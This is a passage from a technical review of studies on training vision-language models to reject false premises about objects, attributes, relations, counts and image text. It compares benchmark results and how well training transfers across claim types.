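GPT-4o grades the answers by deciding whether the model rejected the premise. A refusal such as "I can't tell" counts as a rejection, so the scores do not separate premise correction from declining to answer. The paper reports recall $R$, the share of false premises that the model rejects, and precision $P$, the share of its rejections that are right. Because the two halves of each set are equal in size, these figures also give the share of true premises that the model rejects:

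$$\text{over-correction rate} = R\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

The table shows the rates before and after training.

| Model | False premises rejected, photographs | True premises rejected, photographs | False premises rejected, generated | True premises rejected, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.0% → 73.1% | 2.0% → unclear | 6.6% → 71.0% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 9.6% → 78.3% | 2.0% → 9.2% | 6.4% → 78.8% | 0.0% → 0.4% |
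| LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B | 16.5% → 74.3% | 6.8% → 19.3% | 28.0% → 74.2% | 0.6% → 1.6% |

One entry is unclear because the published scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B contradict each other. The paper reports precision and recall of 73.1% and an accuracy of 84.5%, which cannot all be correct. Depending on which score is wrong, the trained model rejected between 4% and 27% of the true premises.

The ability to reject false premises carried over completely from generated pictures to photographs. Over-correction, or rejecting true premises, was almost absent on generated pictures but rose noticeably on photographs. Some of the true premises about photographs may be doubtful, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the comparison, also rejected about 19% of them, compared with about 5% on generated pictures. But doubtful premises can't explain why the same LLaVA models rejected more of the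 true premises about photographs after training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues do not publish scores by category, before or after training. Even if they did, the scores would only compare different kinds of absent object.

### A change of question form

The most informative experiment on transfer is in the supplement. Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B only on presupposition questions, probably only those with false premises. After training on 6,000 examples, the model rejected 75.0% of false premises, up from 6.4%. But its score on POPE, which asks directly whether an object is in the image, fell from 85.2% to 83.5% because it now denied objects that were there. Both tests concern absent objects, so the training brought no benefit on the direct questions even though the type of claim stayed the same and only the form of the question changed.

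The POPE score rose to 88.1% with the full mixture. Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to the 2,000 direct questions about objects, but the mixture also added true-premise questions and descriptions, so their experiment does not show which addition helped. Once the training includes direct questions, POPE no longer tests a new question form.

Improvement on direct questions does not guarantee improvement on presupposition questions either. HA-DPO, an earlier method that also uses preference pairs to reduce hallucination, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 85.2% to 86.6%, but the share of false premises the model rejected on CP-Bench's photographs fell from 3.0% to 2.4%. The POPE gain was small, so there was little improvement to carry over, but the result is consistent with the gap that Wang and colleagues found between direct and presupposition questions in newer models.

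Encouragingly, the POPE gains from Antidote's full mixture grew as the absent object became more plausible, whereas those from LRV-Instruction shrank. With Antidote, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 1.3 points on random objects, 3.1 on common ones and 4.3 on objects that usually accompany those in the picture. The model already scored 89.6% on random objects before this training, which left less room for improvement there. Still, a general tendency to say "no" would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which is what one would expect if training with plausible missing objects made the model rely less on which objects usually appear together.

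### Descriptions and general ability

Antidote also made the models' own descriptions more accurate. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of descriptions that mention an absent object fell from 19.4% to 9.4%. The rate on SHR fell from 36.7% to 18.1%. SHR is a broader measure in which GPT-4 checks each sentence for errors, including wrong attributes.

The model's training data included 8,000 descriptions, so these results do not establish transfer from false-premise questions to descriptions, or from objects to attributes. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on these descriptions, the share of its own descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell to 10.2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from direct training. They do not report SHR for a model trained only on questions. SHR also counts errors the model makes unprompted, and a model that describes a horse's colour correctly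 may still go along with a user who gets it wrong.

The gains depend on the training method and its settings, and they can come with a large loss of general ability. SFT on the same preferred answers also helped on CP-Bench, but it lowered the score on MMBench, a test of general ability, from 64.3 to 59.6, while DPO raised it to 65.4. Wu, Zhang and colleagues train a small set of added weights. With half the standard number of these weights, the model barely improved on CP-Bench's generated pictures. With twice the standard number, it did better on those pictures than the standard version, but its MMBench score fell to 47.3.

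No later published work appears to test an Antidote-trained model on false counts, attributes, relations or image text. Comparing the original and trained models on such questions would be enough to measure the raw gains. The closest experiment for estimating a transfer ratio is FINER, in which Xiao and colleagues trained one model only on false objects.

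## FINER: training on one claim type and testing on the others

FINER is a benchmark and training method published at CVPR 2026, a large computer vision conference. In the same paper, Xiao and colleagues describe the most direct known test of transfer between claim types. They trained copies of one model, each on only one type (false objects, false attributes, false relations or "what" questions), then tested every copy on all four. For comparison, the experiment includes scores from before training, true-premise controls and, for each test, a copy trained on that type.

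Training on false objects improved scores on all the other tests. It achieved nearly all of the small gain that direct training produced on attributes, about a quarter of the gain on relations and 15% of the gain on "what" questions.

### Building a question from a list

Each question starts from a list of the objects in an image, their attributes and their relations to each other. Xiao and colleagues made two sets of questions. FINER-CompreCap has 560 photographs, for which people had already written the lists. FINER-DOCCI has about 5,000 images, and the language model Gemini-2.0-Flash extracted their lists from long captions written by people. The transfer experiment uses only FINER-CompreCap.

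A language model then writes four false alternatives to each entry. For a door frame, these might be a pillar, an archway, a baseboard and a banister. The language model doesn't see the image, so an alternative may be true. Xiao and colleagues therefore had a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, pick the true entry from the five. When it confidently picked a wrong one, the language model wrote a replacement. In one picture, the language model replaced "ground", an alternative to "wall", with "ceiling" because the ground was plainly visible. In a quality check on FINER-CompreCap, Qwen2.5-VL-72B picked a false alternative for 10% of the objects, 9% of the attributes and 6% of the relations. Some of these items may only be difficult, but others are probably mislabelled.

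The true version of a question combines several entries from the list, and the false version swaps one of them for an alternative. In FINER-CompreCap, a question can name up to six objects, or up to three attributes or relations of one object. The aim is to hide a small error in a mostly correct description, where models find it hard to spot. When Xiao and colleagues asked InternVL-3.5-14B yes/no questions about a single wrong object, such as a wolf where the picture shows a cat, it correctly answered "no" about 80% of the time. That rate fell to about 20% when the error came at the end of a long description. The errors in the long questions also differ from those in the short ones, so length may not be the only cause.

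In FINER-CompreCap, 58% of the question pairs about attributes and 57% of those about relations mention only one attribute or relation.

### Four settings and five options

Xiao and colleagues divide the questions into four settings. The examples below are simplified and are all about one photograph of a puppy and a cat looking out of a door.

| Setting | False version of the question | What the image shows |
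|---|---|---|
| Objects | Can you see a cat and a pillar? | A cat and a door frame |
| Attributes | Can you see the kneeling puppy? | A standing puppy |
| Relations | Can you see the puppy facing away from the door? | A puppy looking out of the door |
| "What" questions | What is looking out of the light grey door? | A dark green door |

Only objects, attributes and relations are separate claim types. The false claim in a "what" question is about an attribute, but the question takes the claim for granted instead of asking whether it is true.

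Every question has five options in random order. In the first three settings, one option begins with "Yes" and repeats the description in the question. The other four begin with "No, but I can see" and give different descriptions. If the question is about a cat and a pillar, the right option is the "No" option with the cat and the door frame. In the "what" setting, four options name an object and the fifth corrects an attribute. For the question about the light grey door, the option "the puppy" is wrong because choosing it means accepting the false colour. The right option corrects the colour to dark green.

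In the first three settings, the true and false versions of a question offer the same five descriptions, and only one fits the image. A model could get both right by choosing the description that fits best and ignoring the question. It would have to examine the image carefully, but it wouldn't have to notice that the user is wrong. A "what" question is closer to premise correction, because the model has to choose the correction over an object that really is looking out of the door.

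The score is paired accuracy. Random guessing gives 4%, but in the first three settings a guesser that first chooses "yes" or "no" with equal probability would get 6.25%. Four people who answered 20 questions per setting scored 92.5% to 97.5% on FINER-CompreCap.

### The training data

Xiao and colleagues built their training data from PixMo, a different collection of images with long captions, to avoid overlap with the benchmark. The language model Phi-4-14B extracted a phrase from the caption for each setting and then made one element of it false. Each image gave up to eight training examples, a true and a false question for each of the four settings. The researchers checked the benchmark's false phrases against the images, but they describe no such check for the training data.

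In one example from the object data, the image contains a sofa, and the false question asks whether it includes a book, a chair, a castle, a gate and a door. The preferred answer begins with "No" and gives the same list with a sofa instead of the chair. The rejected answer begins with "Yes" and repeats the list from the question. The matching true question includes the sofa in its list. Its preferred answer is "Yes" with that list, and its rejected answer is "No" with the list that has the chair.

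In both versions the preferred answer mentions the sofa. As in the test, the model can find the better answer by comparing the two answers with the image, whatever the question was. In the "what" data, however, the model has to compare the question with the image, because the two versions of a question share the same pair of answers with the preference reversed, as Xiao and colleagues explain in the supplement. For example, one false question asks where a man with a red and gold striped tie is. The preferred answer corrects the colours of the tie, and the rejected answer gives his location, a wooden podium. When the question describes the tie correctly, the answer giving his location is preferred.

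The training uses the DPO loss given earlier, with a small set of added weights and one pass over the data, or about 2,500 steps for 160,000 examples in batches of 64. Xiao and colleagues limited the amount of data because longer training drove the loss on unseen examples from the same source close to zero, while test scores barely improved or even fell. The model could therefore learn to recognise the preferred answers almost perfectly in the training format without doing much better on the benchmark. Wording may be part of the reason, since a phrase that a language model has altered can sound less natural than one from a caption.

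### Results of training on one setting at a time

For the transfer experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained four copies of InternVL-3.5-8B on one setting each and a fifth on a mixture of all four. Every copy received 160,000 examples, so the mixture has roughly 40,000 from each setting. The number of images probably differed, though. The mixture comes from a pool of about 440,000 examples, or roughly 110,000 per setting, so the single-setting copies must have needed a larger pool or repeated examples.

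The table's first four columns show paired accuracy on FINER-CompreCap. RePOPE tests object presence with yes/no questions, and MMStar tests general ability.

| Training data | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions | RePOPE | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 | 91.5 | 68.0 |
| Objects only | 78.8 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 28.7 | 93.5 | 67.9 |
| Attributes only | 71.3 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 26.5 | 91.5 | 68.2 |
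| Relations only | 69.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 24.1 | 91.4 | 67.7 |
| "What" questions only | 75.9 | 75.3 | 55.0 | 46.5 | 92.9 | 68.3 |
| All four | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 | 93.1 | 68.3 |

The untrained model's scores in the table above differ by up to two points from those in the paper's main results, which are 75.0, 72.5, 49.8 and 23.5. The scores of the model trained on all four settings differ in almost the same way, so the gains from full training are nearly identical, and the cause may be a slightly different version of the questions. Ratios should still use the untrained scores from the table above, because the models trained on a single setting appear only there.

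Training on objects added 4.6 points on objects, 4.5 on attributes, 4.4 on relations and 3.2 on "what" questions. Direct training added 4.8 points on attributes, 16.9 on relations and 21.0 on "what" questions. The transfer ratios from objects are therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{attributes:}\quad & \frac{76.4-71.9}{76.7-71.9}=\frac{4.5}{4.8}\approx 0.94\\[4pt]
\text{relations:}\quad & \frac{54.2-49.8}{66.7-49.8}=\frac{4.4}{16.9}\approx 0.26\\[4pt]
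\text{“what” questions:}\quad & \frac{28.7-25.5}{46.5-25.5}=\frac{3.2}{21.0}\approx 0.15
\end{aligned}
$$

Object training thus raised scores by a similar number of points in every setting, and the ratios differ mainly because direct training helped much more in some settings than in others. On relations and "what" questions, most of the possible improvement required training on examples of that kind.

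The ratio of 0.94 is the least reliable of the three. Its denominator is under five points, and training on the mixture improved attributes more than attribute-only training did, gaining 6.4 points with about a quarter as many attribute examples. If that gain is the denominator, the ratio for attributes falls to 0.70. The same substitution gives 0.31 for relations and 0.30 for "what" questions, so those two ratios are low with either denominator.

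Training on the mixture improved results on relations by 14.3 points, more than three times the gain from training on objects, even though only about 40,000 of the mixture's examples concerned relations.

### Transfer in the other directions

The next table shows every change from the untrained model in percentage points, with the transfer ratio in brackets.

| Training data | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
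|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | +4.6 (direct) | +4.5 (0.94) | +4.4 (0.26) | +3.2 (0.15) |
| Attributes only | −2.9 (−0.63) | +4.8 (direct) | +7.0 (0.41) | +1.0 (0.05) |
| Relations only | −5.0 (−1.09) | +1.1 (0.23) | +16.9 (direct) | −1.4 (−0.07) |
| "What" questions only | +1.7 (0.37) | +3.4 (0.71) | +5.2 (0.31) | +21.0 (direct) |

Nine of the twelve changes outside the trained setting are gains, though generally small ones. The twelve changes average about 1.9 points, compared with 11.8 for direct training.

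Transfer was also asymmetric. Object training helped with attributes and relations, but attribute training lowered the object score by 2.9 points and relation training lowered it by 5.0, possibly because the objects in false attribute and relation questions are usually in the picture and only their description is wrong. A model trained only on such questions may learn to assume that the objects are present. The "what" data have the same property, and training on them did not lower the object score, but the model may have learned to make that assumption only for "what" questions.

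The copies trained on attributes or relations got worse at finding the error in a list, but barely changed on simple object questions. On RePOPE, which asks about one object at a time, they scored 91.5% and 91.4%, practically the same as the untrained model. Object training raised that score by 2.0 points.

### Attributes in two forms of question

The attribute and "what" settings both concern false attributes, so comparing them shows the effect of question form. The untrained model scored 71.9% on attributes and 25.5% on "what" questions. The two settings use different questions and options, but the gap resembles the one Wang and colleagues found between direct questions about absent objects and questions that presupposed the objects were present.

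After attribute-only training, the model gained only 1.0 point on "what" questions, compared with 21.0 after direct training. The ratio of these gains, 0.05, is lower than the 0.15 for object training, even though attribute-only training used the same claim type as the test. Practice in choosing the right attribute apparently did not teach the model to question an attribute that the user took for granted.

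In the opposite direction, training on "what" questions produced 71% of the direct gain on attributes. That direct gain is again only 4.8 points, but the copy trained on "what" questions was also one of only two that improved in every setting. Only the "what" data require the model to compare the question with the image to tell which answer is better, and this may have taught it something more general. In Antidote, by contrast, training only on presupposition questions slightly lowered accuracy on direct ones. That training probably contained no true premises, whereas half of the "what" examples here have true premises.

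Of the twelve changes outside the trained setting, only the six between objects, attributes and relations compare claim types using the same form of question. Four are gains and two are losses, and the average change across the six is +1.5 points.

### Did the model learn a general rejection pattern?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the training fosters "a more general rejection pattern that transfers beyond the seen subset". They say that the copies trained only on objects, relations or "what" questions also improved in other settings. The copies trained on objects and on "what" questions did, but the copy trained on relations became worse in two of the three other settings and gained 1.1 points in the third.

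The object data provide the best evidence for their conclusion. Phi-4-14B's instructions for these data call for plain object names without adjectives, so false attributes and relations should be rare or absent. Attributes and relations are therefore real held-out types for the copy trained on these data, which gained more than four points on each. Because the score is paired accuracy, the copy could not have made these gains by rejecting everything.

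A smaller shift towards "no" might still explain some of these gains. When Xiao and colleagues repeated their study of long descriptions with multiple-choice questions, InternVL-3.5-14B accepted false descriptions much more often than it rejected true ones. If the 8B model has the same bias, answering "no" slightly more often would help it on false versions more than it would hurt it on true ones. Paired accuracy would then rise even if the model checked the image no better. Separate accuracies on true and false versions would reveal such a shift, but there are none for the single-setting copies.

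The gains may also come from the shared format. The three settings with yes/no options use a single question template in the test. Their training questions use five templates, one of which matches the test wording, and all the answers follow the same "Yes" or "No, but" pattern. A copy trained on any of the three therefore gets practice in the format of the other two. The object-trained copy gained 4.6, 4.5 and 4.4 points on the three settings, and learning to handle the format better could well produce such even gains.

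But neither explanation fits the losses. The attribute and relation data use the same templates and the same balance of true and false questions as the object data, so if practice with the format or a greater readiness to say "no" were the main effect, training on attributes or relations should also have raised the object score. A general habit of rejecting false claims would not easily explain the losses either. It seems more likely that object training taught the model something useful for judging other claims, while attribute and relation training taught it more specific skills that partly interfered with judging them.

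### Overlap between the training sets

The other training sets are less cleanly separated than the object data. Attributes can include accessories, such as a dog's collar, so a false attribute may amount to an absent object. Phi-4-14B could also treat a property as a relation. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples from the relation data, the false phrase describes a watch with a white leather band instead of a black one. This is an attribute error, which makes it more striking that training on relations added only 1.1 points on attributes.

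Attribute training added 7.0 points on relations, the largest gain on any setting the model was not trained on. Its instructions exclude spatial relations and actions that involve other main objects, so it should have little direct overlap with relations. They do allow poses and orientations, such as a nose that points to the left, and practice with these could help with some relations.

### How certain the numbers are

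Each row of the results comes from a single training run, and neither the paper nor its supplement gives error bars. A separate comparison gives some idea of the variation. Xiao and colleagues trained the model on the usual mixture and on a version with only natural images, leaving out screenshots, charts and documents. The largest difference between the two models' scores was 1.3 points, on relations, which reflects the change in data as well as chance.

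The number of questions also limits precision. Each setting has 1,583 to 3,150 question pairs, so the standard error of a single score would be about one point if the pairs were independent. Many pairs share a photograph, which adds uncertainty, but testing every copy on the same questions makes the differences between the copies' scores more precise.

Changes of less than two points are therefore too small to interpret, which rules out four of the twelve: attributes to "what" questions, relations to attributes, relations to "what" questions, and "what" questions to objects. Of the eight larger changes, six are gains and two are losses. The ratios from objects to relations and from objects to "what" questions would still be low after an error of a point or two, which would not bring 4.4 close to 16.9 or 3.2 close to 21.0.

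It is less clear whether other models would show the same pattern. On the main version of FINER-CompreCap, training on all four settings raised the object score by 2.1 points for InternVL-3.5-8B and by 23.1 points for LLaVA-1.6-7B, which started at 25.3%. A model with that much more room to improve could show quite different transfer. The single-setting experiment also covers only DPO, and SFT on the same mixture greatly lowered the object score, as described earlier. The results on other benchmarks can't be used to check the pattern, because they come from models trained on all four settings.

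### False counts and text in the image

FINER has no setting for false claims about counts or text in the image, although both can occur in the training data. Attributes may include printed text and numbers, and one sample edit in the instructions for relations changes two plastic bags into three paper ones. A copy trained on attributes, relations or "what" questions may therefore also have been trained to reject such claims.

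For the object data, Xiao and colleagues had Phi-4-14B keep the number when it replaced an object, so two cats could become two bicycles but not three cats. The object-trained copy should therefore have seen true counts in its training questions but no false ones. That would make false counts a suitable held-out type, but the researchers did not test the copy on them.

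## False counts and misread text: MAD-Bench and JBA

MAD-Bench and JBA, the dataset from *Judge Before Answer*, both include false counts and false claims about text in the image, the two claim types that FINER leaves out. Neither can show whether training carries over to untrained types, because MAD-Bench only tests models and JBA's training data covers every type it tests. But their results show how differently the same model can handle different types of false claim, which an overall score easily hides.

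### Absent objects dominate the MAD-Bench score

In the current version of MAD-Bench, from 2024, more than three quarters of the 1,000 questions concern absent objects.

| Claim type | Questions | Effect on the total of a 20-point gain | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent object | 778 | 15.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Scene | 115 | 2.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Text in the image | 51 | 1.0 point | 7.0 points |
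| Count | 32 | 0.6 points | 8.8 points |
| Attribute | 24 | 0.5 points | 10.2 points |

A method that helps only with absent objects could therefore raise the total by 15 points or more. The small categories also have too few questions for most comparisons. The last column gives the standard error of a score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, with $p = 0.5$ and $n$ the number of questions. If one model scores 40% on attributes and another 60%, the 20-point difference is less than 1.5 times its standard error.

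The current version's abstract lists spatial relations as a category, but its results table does not include them. The category comes from the first version, for which Qian and colleagues wrote 850 questions, spread much more evenly across categories: 244 on absent objects, 188 on counts, 136 on attributes, 132 on spatial relations and 122 on scenes. The other 28 used mirrors, optical illusions and paintings that look three-dimensional. No category covered text in the image. Some of the first version's scores are below.

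| Model | Absent object | Count | Attribute | Spatial relation | Scene | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12.4% | 4.8% | 11.1% | 1.5% | 25.6% | 10.4% |
| LRV-V1 | 7.0% | 5.9% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 43.8% | 14.3% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 14.0% | 9.6% | 12.6% | 3.8% | 38.0% | 15.2% |
| CogVLM | 52.7% | 15.0% | 34.1% | 18.3% | 33.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4V | 81.1% | 71.7% | 71.1% | 50.4% | 94.2% | 75.0% |

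The mix of types can greatly affect a model's total score. If CogVLM, an openly available model from 2023, were tested on the current mix and its score on each type stayed the same, its total would rise from 32% to at least 46%, mainly because it does best on absent objects.

Excluding the illusions, nine of the ten models in the first version did worst on either counts or spatial relations. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that newer models rarely correct a wrong location. But false counts are not always harder than absent objects. In the current version, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, a later model in the LLaVA series, scored 68.8% on counts and 49.6% on absent objects.

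### Were earlier training methods ineffective?

According to the MAD-Bench abstract, models that earlier researchers had trained to be robust "are not effective on this new benchmark". The first version of the paper bases this claim on two models: LRV-V1, trained on LRV-Instruction, and LLaVA-RLHF, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to reduce hallucination.

Both scored low, at about 15% overall. But, as with LRV-V2 on FINER, there are no scores from before the special training, so the training may still have helped.

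LRV-V1 scored only 7.0% on absent objects, even though it was trained on LRV-Instruction, which contains many false claims about them. Qian and colleagues suggest that their own questions are harder because they state the false information confidently, while LRV-Instruction relies on a yes/no style that Qian and colleagues avoided. They also think LRV-Instruction's false instructions are not varied enough. If the first explanation is right, the change in the form of the question made LRV-V1 fail on a type of claim it had been trained on.

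### An instruction to check the question

Qian and colleagues also tried placing a paragraph of instructions before each question. In the first version, they told the model to analyse the image and then check whether the question was consistent with it, specifically mentioning colours, shapes, sizes, the setting and the number of items. Prompting doesn't change the model, but it can show whether the same general advice helps equally with every claim type.

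Training vision-language models to correct false premises doesn't appear to carry over to untrained types of claim. In the current version of the MAD-Bench paper, the instruction raised LLaVA-NeXT-13B's score on absent objects from 49.6% to 71.3%, but its score on counts fell from 68.8% to 45.2%. Scores on counts fell in four of the five models that received the instruction.

The count results come from very few questions. The percentages for LLaVA-NeXT-13B match 22 correct answers out of 32 before training and 14 out of 31 after, so one answer seems to be missing from the second score. For the other models, between one and four answers seem to be missing. If LLaVA-NeXT-13B's two scores were independent, the fall in its count score would be about twice its standard error, compared with nine times for the rise on absent objects. The fall on counts also subtracts less than one point from the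 total, while the rise on absent objects adds about 17.

The first version had far more count questions, and there the instruction raised counts in four of five models. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Absent object | Count | Attribute | Spatial relation | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | +12.3 | +1.6 | +21.5 | +16.0 | −0.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | +19.6 | −1.1 | +14.1 | +15.3 | −15.9 |
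| mPLUG-Owl2 | +54.3 | +12.3 | +28.2 | +17.6 | +21.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | +44.4 | +18.2 | +8.2 | +22.1 | +33.1 |
| GPT-4V | +1.7 | +10.7 | +17.8 | +25.2 | +1.7 |

The instruction therefore doesn't reliably make models worse at rejecting false counts, but its effect varies widely by claim type. The average gain was 26 points on absent objects and 8 on counts. LLaVA-RLHF gained 20 points on absent objects but lost 16 on scenes, and that loss is unlikely to be chance because there were over 100 scene questions. GPT-4V gained most on spatial relations, partly because it already did well on absent objects and scenes.

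MAD-Bench has no true-premise controls, so some of the gains may be over-correction. But a uniform increase in suspicion would not explain the losses, because it should raise the score on every type.

### Accepting a count that the model knows is wrong

A model that accepts a false count may simply be bad at counting. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) rules this out by asking three models how many objects a picture contains and keeping only the pictures that they counted correctly. It then asks them to describe one to five more objects than the picture contains, such as four waterlilies when there are three.

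When the picture contained two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They accepted the false one in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. Above four objects, they accepted it in up to 80% or 90% of cases, and the size of the error made little difference. In one extreme test, a model accepted a request to describe 59 cats in a picture of nine. Scores on false counts depend heavily on how many objects the pictures contain, so scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

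The researchers also looked for the attention heads that made each model repeat the false number. Attention heads are small components that pass information between positions in the input. The researchers disabled them one at a time, replacing each head's output with an average, and found a few in each model that were responsible. Disabling three heads in Qwen2-VL-7B reduced the share of answers with the false number from 57% to 3% and raised the share with the true number from 38% to 71%. Disabling ten heads had similar effects in the other two models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Janus-Pro-7B. Disabling the same number of random heads from the same layers made little difference.

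They then disabled the same heads while asking the models to describe objects in a false colour, such as a purple banana.

| Model | False colour accepted | True colour given |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 99% → 5% | 1% → 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 80% → 20% | 20% → 70% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 85% → 45% | 15% → 45% |

Some answers after the change mention no colour at all, so the two columns do not always add up to 100%.

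The researchers chose the heads using counts only, so accepting false counts and accepting false colours must partly depend on the same components. The effect also seems fairly specific to false claims. With the heads disabled, the models still repeated a true sentence about the image at least 96% of the time when asked to, and their accuracy on POPE's direct questions about objects stayed the same or rose by a point.

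This is encouraging for transfer, since training on false counts that weakened these heads could also help with false colours. But the experiment disabled the heads directly, and fine-tuning on false counts could lower the loss another way, such as by teaching the model to give numbers special attention, which wouldn't help with false colours. The experiment also doesn't cover absent objects in presupposition questions or text in the image.

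### JBA: thirteen subtypes, all of them in training

Li and colleagues sort JBA's thirteen subtypes into three levels:

- perceptual: the existence of objects, visual attributes, numbers, states, text and the meaning of symbols
- cognitive: spatial relations, interactions, part–whole relations, emotions and scenes
- reasoning: logical relations and common sense

Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned, through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, to write out an analysis of the image and the premise before answering. Its main score rose from 75.9% to 79.5%.

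It is unclear what that score measures, because its description and formula disagree. Li and colleagues call it false premise coverage and describe it as the share of all questions for which the model correctly identifies a false premise. But their formula adds up the model's "false premise" and "true premise" verdicts without comparing them with the right answers, so it gives 100% whenever every answer receives one verdict or the other.

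The published numbers do fit another interpretation very well, in which the score is ordinary accuracy on a test where half the premises are false. Let $R$ be the share of false premises that the model identifies and $O$ the over-correction rate. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{R + (1-O)}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{R}{R+O}$$

The paper also reports a third score, precision, which is the share of "true premise" verdicts that are right. The solved values of $R$ and $O$ predict it to within 0.3 points for the original and trained models, both on the whole test and at each level. This approach gives the following estimates.

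| Level | Accuracy | False premises identified | True premises rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 77.7% → 81.1% | 68% → 74% | 12% → 11% |
| Cognitive | 71.2% → 75.5% | 55% → 62% | 12% → 11% |
| Reasoning | 84.3% → 86.8% | 80% → 84% | 11% → 10% |
| All | 75.9% → 79.5% | 64% → 70% | 12% → 11% |

The training thus seems to have helped the model identify more false premises without rejecting more true ones. The gains are modest, and the model still missed about 30% of the false premises.

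Even these gains are somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues report the trained model's accuracy with a margin of 0.03 but do not explain what the margin is. If it is a sampling error, it must be three percentage points, because an error of 0.03 percentage points would require over a million test questions. Testing both models on the same questions gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but a 3.6-point gain is not large compared with such a margin.

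Li and colleagues say that reinforcement learning makes the model more robust and adaptable, "particularly when dealing with novel or unseen examples". The test questions may be new, but the training data include every subtype. They also give no results for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unknown. Without results by subtype, we can't tell whether direct training works for false counts and misread text. Both belong to the perceptual level, along with absent objects, and the 3.4-point gain on that level could come from any of its six subtypes.

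JBA could support a proper transfer test with little extra work. Its questions are already labeled by subtype, so researchers would only need to train one model on the full set and another without the number and text subtypes, then compare both with the original model on those two subtypes.

### Newer training data that combine the types

No published training study from 2025 or 2026 seems to hold out false counts or false claims about image text for testing. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) trains on such claims but groups them in one category with other false details, such as patterns. The other four categories in its dataset, KoNA, are details hidden from view, facts that no image could establish, tasks the model cannot perform and unsafe requests.

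Each picture in KoNA comes with a single question and a compound one. For one picture, the single question asks whether there are four elephants in the enclosure, when there are not, and the compound question asks what lies on the ground in front of the four elephants. To pass the compound question, a model must correct the number and answer the rest correctly.

Untrained models did much worse on compound questions. GPT-5 passed 63% of the single false-premise questions and 14% of the compound ones. Some of the gap comes from having to answer the second part. But the elephant example also changes from a direct question to one that assumes the false number, and that change alone often lowers accuracy.

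Kim and colleagues trained two small models on 1,300 examples, using 1,200 for supervised fine-tuning and the other 100 for reinforcement learning. At most about 260 of the 1,300 contained a false premise.

| Model | Single questions | Compound questions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 40% → 86% | 10% → 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35% → 86% | 9% → 72% |

These gains are much larger than JBA's, but the models also started much lower. The gains also suggest that the skill carries over between question forms, because only 100 of the training examples, spread over all five categories, were single questions. However, KoNA's fully answerable controls correspond to the compound questions, so some of the improvement on single questions could come from a greater tendency to object.

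None of this shows whether a model trained only on false colours or patterns would reject a false number or a misquoted sign, because the training includes all these types of claim and the scores combine them.

### An experiment that leaves counting out

*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) comes closer to a transfer test for counts, although its questions do not contain false premises. One question, for example, is how many cars are visible, and the options are one right answer and two wrong ones. The other questions are about spatial relations, colours and part–whole relations.

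Three models were trained on different selections of these types, with three runs for each kind of training. The main test used counting questions from a separate benchmark, CV-Bench. Training on spatial questions alone raised accuracy on the counting questions from 63.1% to 67.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 61.5% to 65.4% for Idefics2-8B. The gain was significant in two of the three runs for LLaVA-NeXT and in all three for Idefics2. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve significantly.

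Training on all four types did not help, even though counting was one of them. LLaVA-NeXT reached 64.2%, not a significant change, while Idefics2 fell to 59.0% and LLaVA-1.5 fell from 53.3% to 48.2%. One possible reason is that the models learned which numbers were likely to be right. After this training, Idefics2's accuracy on the training benchmark's counting questions, with a grey image in place of the real one, rose from 30.9% to 39.3%.

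These results don't give a usable transfer ratio, because no model was trained only on counting, and if the mixed training is used in place of direct training, the ratio's denominator is close to zero or negative. But the gains from spatial training show that practice with one type of visual detail can make a model slightly better at another. For false counts, that would help only where the model miscounts, and the waterlily experiment shows that models often accept a false number even when they have counted correctly.

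Learning to choose the right answer from a list can make a model more likely to agree with false claims. Chodavarapu also tested the models on true and false statements about spatial relations. After training that included the other question types, LLaVA-1.5 called 92% to 100% of the statements true, although only about half were. On the hardest POPE questions, training on all four types raised its share of "yes" answers from 43% to 62% and lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points. The training included many wrong answers for the model to avoid, but no questions in which the user's claim was false.

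## User insistence over several turns

After a model says there is no cat in the picture, the user may insist that there is one. This changes the situation but not the type of claim, so a model could learn to reject every type of false claim and still give in when the user insists. It could also learn to keep its answer even when the user is right.

Studies of insistence cover three situations:

| Situation | Example | Giving in |
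|---|---|---|
| Attached opinion | The user asks how many bananas there are and adds "I see 4 bananas here", when there are two | The model answers "four" |
| Denial | The model has correctly answered "two", and the user replies that this is wrong | The model changes its answer |
| Repeated description | The user calls a train a bus in seven successive questions | The model answers about the "bus" without comment |

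A user who attaches an opinion or denies the answer is openly disputing it, while a user who repeats a description builds it into the question, like the false premises in earlier sections.

### Opinions attached to the question

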